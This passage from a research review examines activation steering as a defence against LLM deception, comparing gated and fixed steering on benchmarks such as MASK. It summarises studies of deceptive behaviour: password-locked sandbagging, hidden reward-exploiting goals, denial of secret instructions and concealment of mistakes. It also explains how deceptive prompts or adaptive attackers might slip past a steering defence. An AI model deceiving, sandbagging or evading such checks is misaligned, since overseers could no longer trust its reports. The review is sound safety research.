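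They also tested whether the model stayed on topic after correcting itself, with steering still applied. A separate judge scored the continuation 8.7 when the model had no text to continue, 30.4 when it continued an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 when it continued its own correction. Having on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the gain, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

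In these experiments the model returned to the task in its prompt. This could work against honesty steering, because if the task is to conceal a fault, returning to it means taking back the disclosure. But an honest answer to a direct question is still on topic, so it may not cause a restart as readily as a passage about body positions. McKenzie and colleagues did not test honesty steering and list it as an open question.

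The 3.8% figure also counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any case where a model drifted back without saying so. The steered answer in which Glover's model disclosed its error rate and then dismissed it as a measurement error may be an example, but one answer isn't enough to show that.

A prompt can encourage such corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself straying, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. A deceptive prompt could similarly tell a model to stop and return to the deception if it noticed itself disclosing the truth. An honest sentence early in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the rest will be honest.

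### What gated steering can and cannot fix

Fixed steering adds a set amount along the honesty direction, so a sufficiently forceful order can outweigh it. Gated steering seems to avoid this problem. The gated rule that moves tokens to a target value sets their position along that direction however far the order had pushed them, so a stronger order doesn't change where they end up along it.

An order can also act through other directions, though. Divide its force e into a part that acts along the honesty direction, e₁, and a part that acts elsewhere, e₂. If gating returns the token to its ordinary honest position, it removes e₁ and leaves

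logit P(honest) = b − e₂

With b = 3 and e = 6 as before, gating restores honesty to 95% if e₂ is 0, but honesty is only 50% if e₂ is 3. Doubling that instruction's strength raises e₂ to 6 and lowers honesty to 5%, even though the projection hasn't changed. A target beyond the ordinary honest position would increase b, but the coherence limit restricts this too. If an instruction acts only through other directions, the token may stay on the honest side of the boundary, in which case the gate never opens.

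The mirror rule, by contrast, moves a token further the more dishonest it was. At the strength Herbster and colleagues chose for Llama, a token crosses the boundary and ends up seven times as far from it as it started. An instruction to deceive that pushed a token further back along the honesty direction would therefore produce a larger correction, which at some point could push the token outside the range of coherent text.

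Experiments with a different direction show that fixing a model's projection onto one direction does not fully determine its behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. An answer's position along this direction only moderately predicted whether the model would comply with a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant along this direction, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers, so the difference between them must lie in other directions.

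Lu and colleagues also tested a form of gated steering that raises any projection below a threshold to that threshold. When prompts used a persona to obtain harmful answers, this method reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B still played an insider-trading broker but refused or redirected the unethical requests, so the instruction kept part of its effect while the projection stayed within the normal range.

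Later layers can also lower a projection again after it has been set at one layer. Lu and colleagues had to apply their rule at several layers at once to get a useful effect, and chose 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. Herbster and colleagues got large gains in honesty by steering a single layer of the same Llama model, so several layers aren't always necessary.

How much this weakens honesty steering depends on the size of e₂, which none of these studies measured. Glover's results suggest that it could be small. His separate vectors for concealment, falsehood and minimisation each reduced deception in general, but none gave separate control over its own kind. Different forms of dishonesty may therefore share much of their representation. But Herbster and colleagues note that different kinds of non-compliance had distinct directions in work on refusal, so one vector may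 not be enough for some threats. Testing a gated model with increasingly forceful orders would help settle this. Honesty should stay level if the orders act along the steered direction, and fall if they act elsewhere.

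## Results when the prompt tells the model to lie

The log-odds model predicts that steering will make a model more honest when the prompt tells it to lie, but not by how much. Published gains range from under 7 percentage points to more than 90. The studies use different models, prompts and definitions of an honest answer, so the size of a gain is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

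### Modest gains in small models

Ren and colleagues tested honesty steering in the paper that introduced MASK. They applied LoRRA, which trains a model to produce steered activations itself, to two Llama-2 models. LoRRA raised the share of examples without a lie by 6.6 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 points in the 13-billion-parameter model, but both still lied on some examples.

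The researchers also placed a short "developer" prompt ahead of each example's own system prompt, telling the model to respond honestly and truthfully. This raised the score by 12.2 points in the smaller model and 8.8 in the larger. Averaged across the two models, the prompt and the adapters produced nearly the same gain, about 10 points each, so a developer in 2025 would have had little reason to train adapters instead of writing a one-sentence prompt. Some of either gain could also come from vaguer answers, because this score doesn't count evasions as lies.

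Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, got larger gains on the same benchmark without any training. Their method steers many layers at once, strongly in the middle of the model and weakly towards either end. The strength at layer ℓ follows a bell curve:

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer at the centre of the curve and σ sets its width. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength, layer 12 about 61% of it and layer 8 about 14%. Each layer has its own steering vector. The researchers computed it from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts by finding the main direction in which the activations at the last token differed.

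The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. The table gives results for three other models and for steering only the best layer they found.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The unsteered scores are very low for MASK. Grok 2 lied the most of the well-known models that Ren and colleagues list, at 63.0%, and it would still score 37 if evasions counted as honest. Góral and colleagues therefore very probably counted only openly honest answers. If so, a model couldn't have raised its score by becoming vaguer, which makes the gains more convincing in that respect. The steered Llama model, however, still failed to give an openly honest answer on 62% of the examples.

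Steering a single layer made two of the Qwen models less honest than no steering, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. They ran the search on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, including that quarter, which should have raised the scores of both methods. Steering with the bell curve avoided these losses, although steering a single layer did better on Mistral-7B.

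Góral and colleagues tested whether the shape of the curve mattered or only the total amount of steering. In two models, they kept the total fixed and distributed it at random, equally across all layers, or equally within a band around the best single layer. The bell curve did best in both models. But they had tuned its centre and width, while the other distributions had nothing to tune, so some of its advantage may come from the tuning.

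They also trained LoRRA adapters for the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The adapters raised honesty, but less than the bell curve did. The small gains that Ren and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to LoRRA itself, as well as to the age of the models.

### A direct order to lie

Most MASK prompts give the model a reason to lie. Huan and colleagues explicitly told Llama-3.1-8B to lie, and it answered honestly 20% of the time. They computed steering vectors from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair eliciting a true statement and the other an untrue one. Adding the vectors at layers 10 to 15 with a strength of 1.0 raised the rate of honest answers to 60%. Subtracting them reduced it to zero.

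If the model would have answered every question honestly without the order to lie, this is a recovery of (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 50%. If it would have answered fewer honestly, the recovery would be higher. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

Llama-3.1-8B gained 17 points on MASK under the bell curve and 40 points here. Because the model is the same, the larger gain must come from the prompts, the vectors or the scoring.

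Huan and colleagues also tested a model that had an incentive to lie but no fixed instruction to do so. The model played a salesperson who spoke with a buyer for three rounds about a product with known strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers scored it for honesty and for sales. The balance between the two varied with the personality prompt. Steering towards honesty reduced sales, but at a given level of honesty, the steered salespeople generally sold more than those whose honesty came from the personality prompt alone. This suggests that a company that wants an honest sales assistant could lose fewer sales by steering the model than by relying on a personality prompt.

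Some prompts specify how to deceive, so it matters whether steering against one kind of lie also works against others. Huan and colleagues computed separate vectors for white and malicious lies, and for lies of omission and commission, and report that they could strengthen or suppress each type. In contrast, none of Glover's vectors gave separate control over one kind of deception. If lies do separate as cleanly as Huan and colleagues report, a vector made from fabrications might not stop a model from lying by omission. Luikham's results are mildly reassuring, because vectors made from ordered deception worked against both fabrication and omission.

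### Orders to deflect questions about a mistake

Herbster and colleagues ran the most detailed test of honesty steering against deceptive system prompts. They wrote 112 new scenarios about the model's own mistakes, in the same form as the 50 used to build the steering vector, and tested the model on them with the system prompt that tells it to deflect.

A judge model scores the answer against a record of what the model should have disclosed. Scores of 15 to 29 mean active suppression, 60 to 75 partial disclosure, 76 to 89 good disclosure with minor hedging, and 90 or more full disclosure.

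The table shows scores and recovery for fixed steering and the two gated rules, StTP (which moves tokens to a target value) and StMP (which mirrors them across the boundary).

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B score | Recovery | Qwen3.6-27B score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, unsteered | 93 | – | 94 | – |
| Deceptive prompt, unsteered | 24 | 0% | 31 | 0% |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 74% | 80 | 78% |
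| StTP | 77 | 77% | 66 | 56% |
| StMP | 62 | 55% | 54 | 37% |

On Llama, the best method raised the average score from the band for active suppression to the bottom of the band for good disclosure, but individual scores probably varied widely. Herbster and colleagues give margins of about 3 points for the steered scores. If these are standard errors across the 112 scenarios, as in the paper's toxicity test, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 29 under StTP and 35 under StMP, compared with about 8 for the honest baseline. With an average of 77 and a maximum of 100, a spread that wide means many answers disclosed nearly everything while a substantial minority still hid a good deal.

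The test probably overstates the benefit of steering, because Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each method using results on the same 112 scenarios. The best of several hundred settings tends to be partly lucky, but with margins of error of 3 points, luck can't account for much of a gain of 38 to 53 points.

The similarity between the contrast data and the test is harder to dismiss. The test scenarios are new, but the instruction to lie takes a form already used in the contrast data, so the vector may work partly by cancelling a familiar instruction, as Luikham's ordered vectors may do.

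Herbster and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts through a conversation. In 20 longer scenarios, the system prompt told the model to admit as little as possible about a failure with several parts. Some of the failures came from software work, such as publishing a live access key, and others from well-known scandals, such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A simulated user asked about one hidden part in each of five turns and pressed further whenever the model played down or left out something.

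All three methods came close to the honest baseline in these conversations, doing better than they did with a single question. Persistent questioning may help because a model can deflect one general question more easily than five specific ones. Fixed steering made the model repeat itself most, while StMP made it repeat itself little more than the honest model did.

Steering lowered Llama's MMLU score, which was 82.2 without it. StTP, the most effective method on the honesty scenarios, reduced the score to 65.8, and fixed steering reduced it by about 13 points. StMP kept it at 78.9 but restored the least honesty. Anyone choosing between the gated methods for Llama would have to weigh StTP's 15 extra points on the honesty scale against its 13 fewer points on MMLU. On Qwen, StTP lowered the MMLU score by less than one point, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

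### The same vectors on MASK

MASK is a useful second test of these vectors because Herbster and colleagues reused the vector, layer and strength from their own scenarios without tuning anything for MASK.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Fixed steering | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| StTP | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| StMP | 75.5% | 76.0% |

On Llama, StTP cut the share of responses not counted as honest from 46.4% to 18.8%, a reduction of about 60%. The reduction on Qwen was about 41%. These responses are all lies if evasions count as honest.

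The gains on Llama were largest where the model had to lie about something it knew or about facts supplied in the prompt, and more modest where it had to produce misleading statistics. This may be because in every scenario in the contrast data, the model is given a fact and then asked about it. When the model has to invent a statistic for a persuasive document, there is no stated fact to disclose.

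The three methods also scored much closer together on MASK than on the researchers' own scenarios. The clearest case is StMP on Qwen, which recovered only 37% of the lost honesty on the scenarios but came within three points of the best method on MASK. This may be because the two tests score evasions differently. A partly corrected model might stop asserting the falsehood without stating the truth, which would count as a success on MASK and a failure on the scenarios. Separate figures for open honesty and evasion would show whether this happened.

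### An added order to conceal

Glover reports the largest gains. He took scenarios that already gave the model a motive to hide a fact and added an explicit order to hide it, including the words "Do not reveal the problem. Whatever you do, keep it hidden". Without steering, his four models answered honestly in 0% to 7% of runs.

Steering raised the share of honest answers to 77% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 89% in the 12-billion one, 99% in the 27-billion one and 88% in Llama-3.3-70B. Glover also tried a competing instruction to answer honestly even if the truth was inconvenient. This produced honest answers in only 1% to 11% of runs.

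Ren and colleagues' honesty prompt raised scores on MASK by about 10 points, but there it mostly had to counter an incentive to lie. Glover's test combined an honesty instruction with an order to lie, and the models nearly always followed the order to lie. Glover's result is the best available evidence that steering can work when telling a model to be honest doesn't. It doesn't show that steering beats every prompt, because Glover reports only one wording, and a more forceful or better placed instruction might work better.

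This result needs more caution than the others. Glover founded CapSen AI and is reporting on his own company's work, in a blog post that also credits the AI model Claude Opus. Luikham's closest equivalent did much worse, though Luikham applied it differently.

It is also unclear whether the test scenarios were new to the vector. Glover built the vector from 48 scenarios and describes no separate set for testing steering, so he probably tested it on the same scenarios with the order added. He did test detection on new scenarios, by leaving out one scenario at a time and computing the direction from the rest.

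It is hard to judge how much this inflates the result. The vector is a simple difference between two averages, so it can't memorise 48 scenarios the way a trained model might. In the detection test it still ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, so it doesn't rely heavily on any one scenario. The contrast data also didn't include the order to conceal, so the vector isn't merely cancelling an instruction it was built from. But all 48 scenarios belong to three families (sales pressure, hiding one's own failure and protecting oneself from shutdown), so success on them is weak evidence about deception for other reasons.

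The choice of vector may also have helped. Glover tested four vectors in each model: one for deception in general and one each for concealment, falsehood and minimisation. The general vector worked best in the smallest Gemma model and in Llama, and the falsehood vector worked best in the other two. All four vectors raised honesty far above the unsteered level. But if the headline figures use the best vector for each model, they are somewhat higher than a developer should expect from a vector chosen in advance.

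Glover used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to label the responses used to build the vector. If Gemini also scored the steered answers, any consistent grading error, such as missing the exaggeration in the battery example, would affect both the vector and the test.

### Why the results differ

Herbster and colleagues report that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60%. They contrast this with the 15% reduction from steering in Wang and colleagues' comparison at Anthropic, where prompting and fine-tuning did better. But Herbster and colleagues don't test their own steering against an honesty instruction or an honesty fine-tune under the same deceptive prompt, so it is unclear whether steering works better than these alternatives.

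Gating is the easiest explanation to set aside for the difference between these results and the weak ones, because fixed steering, an older and simpler method with no gate, also did well. With Herbster and colleagues' vector, it reached 77.1% on MASK in Llama, only four points below StTP. On Qwen it did slightly better than both gated methods.

Some evidence suggests that **model size** matters. Glover used the same method on the three Gemma models, and the results improved steadily with size. Góral and colleagues found that their steered Llama models became more honest as size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters. But Glover's smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, gained at least 70 points, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained under 7 from the bell curve. The tests differ, so this comparison is rough, but size is unlikely to be the main cause of such a large gap.

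The choice of layer matters within a study, as the searches by Herbster and colleagues and by Glover showed, but it explains the differences between studies less well. Góral and colleagues also searched for the best layer, and single-layer steering still reduced honesty in two of their models. Finding the best layer can't help much if the vector itself is poor.

**Which tokens receive the vector** has a large and well-tested effect. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer's tokens, steering weakened on Qwen as it had on Llama, with a recovery of 13% to 25%. An earlier study that did not steer the prompt's tokens could therefore have underestimated how well steering works. However, Glover describes adding the vector while the model generates its answer and still reports honest answers in 77% to 99% of runs. Either his vector is strong enough to work without changing the prompt's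 activations, or his scenarios are easier to correct.

**Contrast data** is the explanation that Herbster and colleagues emphasise most, but it has the least direct evidence. The number of examples doesn't seem to matter much, since their 50 scenarios gave better results than Huan and colleagues' 200 pairs of prompts. The content could well matter, because Herbster and colleagues' dishonest examples are full answers that the model wrote while hiding a specific mistake, whereas Góral and colleagues used only the activations at the end of a prompt. But Herbster and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment with older contrast data while keeping the model, layer and steering rule the same. Doing so would be fairly easy and would show how much of the improvement comes from the data.

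The scoring rule affects how large a gain looks, and no study has applied its own rule to another study's answers. Góral and colleagues' 38% very probably counts only openly honest answers, while Herbster and colleagues' 81.2% very probably includes evasions. Glover's 88% is the share of answers graded honest, whereas Herbster and colleagues' 77 is an average score on a scale that gives credit for partial disclosure. Two of these figures can differ by 40 points without the models behaving very differently. Gains within each study are safer to interpret because the same rule applies before and after steering.

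Differences in scoring can't fully explain these results, because single-layer steering reduced honesty on Qwen while steering greatly increased it in Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, each measured against its own baseline. The most plausible explanation is that steering can restore much of the honesty that an order to lie removes when it uses a good vector, a suitable layer, and both the prompt and the answer, and that several earlier studies lacked at least one of these. Only the effects of layer and token position have direct experimental support.

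### Attackers who know the steering rule

Every test so far uses prompts written without regard to the steering. MASK's pressure prompts, Herbster and colleagues' instructions to deflect, and Glover's order to conceal don't change in response to the steered model's answers. These tests measure how well steering works against ordinary instructions to deceive, which is useful for an operator worried about a careless or dishonest system prompt.

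An attacker who knows the vector, the layer and the rule for applying it can look for prompts on which the steering works poorly. Such an attacker could succeed often even if the average score on a fixed test set is high, because the attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from that set. The wide spread in Herbster and colleagues' scores suggests that the steering already fails on some prompts that nobody designed to defeat it.

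Gated steering also depends on deception reliably falling on the dishonest side of its boundary. The results on fixed prompts support this for ordinary deception, but they can't show whether it would still hold against someone searching for exceptions.

In Glover's threat model, the operator controls the model's activations and the adversary controls only the prompt. Keeping the steering vector secret might help the operator, but the models in all these steering experiments have public weights, so an adversary could compute a similar vector and study its effects on a private copy. None of the five studies measures honesty against an adversary who adapts to the steering this way.

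## Inputs unlike the steering data

Steering can also fail without an attacker, because the inputs a model receives in use differ from the contrast data. Herbster and colleagues computed their honesty vector from single exchanges in which a user asks about a mistake the model has made. A deployed model might be steered with the same vector while it flatters a customer, negotiates over a long conversation or answers a chemistry question.

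Tan and colleagues found that a vector can fail or reverse on some inputs. One explanation, from Braun and colleagues (2025) as summarised in *AntiPaSTO*, is that subtracting one average from another gives a dependable vector only if the model represents the behaviour as a single coherent direction. If the model represents admitting a mistake and refusing to flatter as different directions, a vector for the first may have no effect on the second.

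### Other kinds of lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested honesty techniques on five kinds of lie. The techniques could use examples of honesty from elsewhere, but not labelled examples from the five test settings. The researchers reasoned that honesty matters most where nobody can check the model's answers, and that such labels would not exist there.

| Setting | What the model hides or misstates | Why it does so |
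|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact it knows or finds in the prompt | The prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie |
| Harm Pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question | The user seems to want the answer in order to do harm |
| Password Lock | The solution to a maths problem | Fine-tuning made it do worse unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it can follow | Fine-tuning taught it to deny knowing of any such instruction |
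| Auditing game | Its goal of exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers during training | Training taught it not to reveal the goal |

The first two settings use the standard Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two use a fine-tuned version of it, and the last uses a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5. For Harm Pressure, the researchers kept only questions that Claude answered correctly when asked neutrally and incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm, so the honesty rate there is zero without any technique.

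Password Lock is the least certain case of lying, because the model may not know that its answers are wrong. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues took their steering vector from a single contrastive pair. In both examples, a system prompt gives the model harmful instructions and a user asks whether it has harmful goals, but the model confesses in one and denies it in the other. The vector is the difference between the two examples' last-token activations in a middle layer. They tried a few steering strengths between 1 and 2.

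Steering made the models more honest, but less so than simple honesty prompts or fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. This combination reached about 80% or more on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. In the auditing game, the hardest setting, fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting reached 10%.

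This is good evidence that a quickly made vector does not beat the alternatives, but weaker evidence about steering in general, because the two methods used very unequal data. The fine-tuning data came from a process that began with about 10,000 harmful system prompts, while the vector came from one. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios and searched every layer. Wang and colleagues tried simpler contrast pairs, but these worked less well, so a short search for better data didn't solve the problem.

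Wang and colleagues advise caution about their negative results because the techniques might do better with dedicated development. They note that steering has already been useful in audits of frontier models, and suggest that honesty may be harder to steer than other concepts.

In some of these settings, a gain from steering may not come from the vector's direction. The researchers also tried fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations. It generally didn't help, but it worked extremely well on Password Lock. The noise was random, not directed toward honesty, so it must have worked by disrupting the model's trained habit of underperforming. A steering vector could raise the score in the same way. Only a comparison with random vectors of the same size would show whether its direction mattered.

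A vector from a single example can still carry over to other kinds of dishonesty. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) showed this for manipulation, which it defines to include answers that are accurate but misleading. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to manipulate users in 13 ways, such as implying expertise it lacked, inventing a consensus or creating false urgency. They later dropped four of these because instructing the model to use them often made little difference.

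Their method finds a steering vector by optimisation instead of by subtracting activations. It takes one question and the more honest answer that the model gives when it is not instructed to manipulate. It then searches for the vector that makes this answer as probable as possible when that instruction is in the prompt. The researchers derived the main vector from one example of false expertise and added it at layer 10 for every category.

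Human annotators compared the manipulative, unsteered answers with the steered ones on 90 questions from the nine remaining categories, and rated the unsteered answer as more manipulative on 89% of the questions. The annotators often disagreed about individual answers, so this figure is better evidence of a general improvement than of success on any one question.

Some of the improvement may be a change of style. The phrases "I'm an AI" and "I am an AI" never appeared in the unsteered manipulative answers, but appeared 105 times in the 520 steered ones. Such a disclaimer can make an answer seem more honest even if the rest changes little. The disclaimers can't explain most of the improvement, though, because at least 415 of the steered answers contained neither phrase.

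Eshuijs and colleagues then trained nine vectors, each on one example from a different category, and tested each vector on all nine categories. They measured the effect indirectly, by having GPT-4.1 score each answer for manipulation while comparing it with a steered version of the same answer. A more honest version should make manipulation easier to spot. Without a comparison answer, GPT-4.1 separated manipulative from ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.846. Eight of the nine vectors raised the AUC, the best of them to 0.911.

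The exception was the vector from an example of invented consensus, which left the AUC at 0.846. The manipulative and ordinary answers in that category were probably too similar in style and content to give the optimisation much contrast.

Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the choice of example. Producing the comparison answer with a plain honesty prompt instead of a vector gave an AUC of 0.876. The nine vectors averaged 0.884, and three did worse than the prompt. The vector behind the main results happened to be the best of the nine. Someone who picks one example at random should therefore expect transfer across categories, but no reliable advantage over asking the model to be honest.

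Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering suits evaluation better than deployment, because a deployed vector has to work on every input, whereas a failed comparison answer leaves the judge's original assessment intact. Their own results qualify the claim about failed answers, because comparison answers produced by simply resampling the model lowered the AUC to 0.778. An uninformative comparison can therefore mislead the judge.

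*AntiPaSTO* tests a larger difference between training and test inputs, going from simple statements about being honest to moral dilemmas. It uses 800 of its persona pairs to train an adjustable edit to the model's weight matrices. A setting of +1 should make the model more honest, and −1 less honest. The test uses 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with values such as loyalty or self-interest, and the model answers yes or no to a proposed action.

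The table shows the results on Gemma-3-1B. The control questions are about things that honesty steering shouldn't affect, such as whether a sum is correct or which colour the model prefers.

| Method | Honesty answers that changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Control answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AntiPaSTO* | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple persona prompt | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
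| Ordinary steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The edit moved answers about honesty in the right direction far more often than prompting did, and ordinary vector addition moved none. But the edit changed an even larger share of the control answers. Some of these may flip easily because they are arbitrary choices, such as one colour over another.

The effects on unrelated questions were also large in another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. *AntiPaSTO* reports that the average change in log-odds between the two settings was 0.8 for questions on honesty, 1.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for arbitrary preferences. The edit therefore seems to change how the model answers yes-or-no questions in general, not only those about honesty.

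The dilemmas measure whether the model recommends honesty when values conflict, which is also different from honesty in the sense used here. A model could advise a worker to admit a mistake and still conceal its own.

Success also varies by model. *AntiPaSTO* combines intended and unintended changes into one score. Steering scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, while simple prompting scored 4.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering scored only 9.4 even after extra tuning, for reasons that remain unclear.

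In all these studies, the vector transfers to some extent beyond the examples that produced it, but how much depends heavily on which examples were used. Herbster and colleagues' vector fits this pattern, with uneven gains across the MASK categories.

### Long interactions

Most contrast data and most tests consist of single exchanges. Herbster and colleagues cite Pres and colleagues (2024) as evidence that such tests overestimate how well steering works. In a multi-turn conversation, the model's steered answers become part of the prompt, so a flaw in one answer can affect the next.

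Their five-turn concealment test gives a more favourable picture. The steered model stayed close to the honest baseline even though the researchers had chosen the layer and strength on single questions. The test also measured whether the model began to repeat itself, in three ways:

- Sentence reuse is the share of sentences in an answer that closely match a sentence from an earlier turn in meaning.
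- Cross-turn repetition is the share of distinct four-word sequences in an answer that already appeared in an earlier turn.
- Within-turn repetition is the share of four-word sequences that recur inside one answer.

The first two measures rise as a conversation goes on, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to match. Each steered model therefore has to be compared with an unsteered one at the same turn. On both measures, fixed steering caused the most repetition, StMP the least, and StTP fell in between. Within-turn repetition stayed below 5% for all three methods, so the models were mostly repeating statements from earlier turns. The high honesty scores suggest that this didn't prevent them from disclosing new facts.

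Some problems may take more than five turns to appear. In the researchers' parallel ten-turn test of compassion steering, within-turn repetition under fixed steering rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Both gated methods stayed coherent. The compassion test used a different vector, layer and strength, so honesty steering may not fail in the same way. Still, a builder who plans to use fixed steering in long conversations should test it at that length.

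One likely reason for the difference is that fixed steering continues after the model has become honest. Under fixed steering, the model's activations stayed far along the honesty direction in every turn, whereas under the gated rules they moved back towards those of an ordinary honest model.

Among Us is a harder test. In this game, two hidden impostors try to win by deceiving the other players, called crewmates. Language models play all the roles and talk to one another. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, using the vector from their scenarios about mistakes. On Llama-3.3-70B, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP.

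Herbster and colleagues report that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who created this version of the game, had found steering ineffective. Better contrast data and a better layer may again explain the difference, but Herbster and colleagues don't report testing this by running the older vector in their own set-up.

The win rate measures honesty only indirectly, because an impostor will lose if it confesses or if it has become worse at the game. Herbster and colleagues left out fixed steering for this reason. StTP lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 16 points, although they describe both gated methods as causing no measurable loss of capability.

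The 80% for StMP, which lowered MMLU by only about three points, is therefore more convincing than the 95%. The crewmates' win rate also rose well above the baseline on Qwen3.6-27B, where neither gated method lowered MMLU scores much. Together these results make it unlikely that a general loss of ability explains the whole effect. Steering the crewmates instead would be a further check. If the vector mainly makes models more honest, it should do little harm to players who have no reason to lie.

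### Ordinary requests

Most requests to a deployed model contain no incentive to lie, and honesty steering should not change the answers to them. Fixed steering can't avoid changing them, because it adds the same vector for every request. Gated steering leaves them unchanged only if ordinary text falls on the honest side of the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues take the boundary from a classifier trained only on honest and dishonest answers about the model's own mistakes. A recipe or a physics solution is neither kind of answer, so it could land on either side. On Llama, text from ordinary test prompts falls near or below the boundary, and the gate opens for much of it even though there is no deception to correct.

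How far a token then moves depends on the steering rule. In the earlier worked example with Llama's steering strengths, the borderline token moves 20.2 units under StTP and 16 under fixed steering, but only 1.6 under StMP, because StMP's correction shrinks near the boundary.

The MMLU losses on Llama follow the same order. StTP's loss equals about a fifth of the questions the unsteered model answered correctly. The steered model then gives wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, which defeats much of the purpose of making it honest.

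Steering also affects requests other than multiple-choice questions. Herbster and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered and unsteered model's answers to everyday instructions. A win rate of 0.50 means that steering made no difference. With the honesty vector on Llama, both fixed steering and StTP fell below 0.50, and StMP preserved quality best. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, also declined under StTP but stayed close to normal under StMP.

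StTP barely affected MMLU scores with the honesty vector on Qwen, and it lowered them by only about four points with the compassion vector on Llama. The damage in other cases therefore seems to come from where ordinary text happens to fall relative to one particular boundary.

Gating can work well when that position is favourable, as a later experiment on toxicity shows. The researchers told Llama to insult people, then used a new vector to steer it back towards civility. All three methods restored most of the lost civility, with scores between 79 and 85, compared with 89 for a normal prompt. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates.

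| Method | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.37 |
| Fixed, α = 3 | 0.06 |
| Fixed, α = 4 | 0.01 |
| StTP, all strengths tested | 0.44–0.51 |
| StMP, all strengths tested | 0.49–0.53 |

Fixed steering needed α = 3 to reach its civility score of 85, and at that strength its answers to everyday instructions almost always lost to the unsteered model's. The researchers measured civility at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same model. The gap between fixed and gated steering is too large for the difference in layers to matter much.

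Benchmarks can miss milder changes. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a second vector to reduce flattery in comments on poems, and also applied it when the prompt already asked for an objective comment. The average comment shrank from 593 to 350 characters and the wording became less varied. Shorter comments aren't necessarily worse, but users would notice the difference. Their manipulation vector hardly changed the length of ordinary answers.

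Honesty steering also shouldn't harm a model's ability to judge whether a statement is true. Wang and colleagues asked models to identify false statements in transcripts, and the average AUC was 0.82 without steering but 0.54, close to guessing, with it. This may be because a vector made from a confession and a denial pushes the model towards admitting fault whatever the transcript contains. An operator who uses a steered model to check other models' claims could therefore get much worse results than with an unsteered one.

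Steering one trait can also change others that neither kind of test covers. Herbster and colleagues cite a benchmark by Siu and colleagues (2025) in which such side effects were common. They also cite a study by Xiong and colleagues (2026) in which steering for harmless purposes made models easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their safety rules. MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores would not reveal these changes, because those tests measure the quality of ordinary answers.

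On Llama, Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering, and the small differences were within measurement noise. Speed is therefore not a reason to switch steering off between risky requests. Whether to leave it on permanently depends on how it affects ordinary answers.

A builder can easily check this before deployment by running a sample of ordinary requests through the model and counting how many tokens fall below the boundary. If many do, lowering the boundary would protect them but let more deception through. Using StMP would also protect them, though on Llama it restored less honesty than StTP. The builder could also add ordinary answers to the honest side of the contrast data, so that the classifier learns to place them there. This might avoid the trade-off, but Herbster and colleagues did not try it.

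## When the model has been fine-tuned since the vector was made

The steering vector, the layer and the gate's boundary all come from one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Developers often fine-tune the model further, and a vector applied at run time then has to work on activations from a different version of the model.

Reusing an old vector saves the work of making new contrast data and searching the layers again. It is also useful for safety when the later checkpoint isn't trusted, either because someone else fine-tuned it or because its training data may have made it dishonest.

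### Rotation and rerouting

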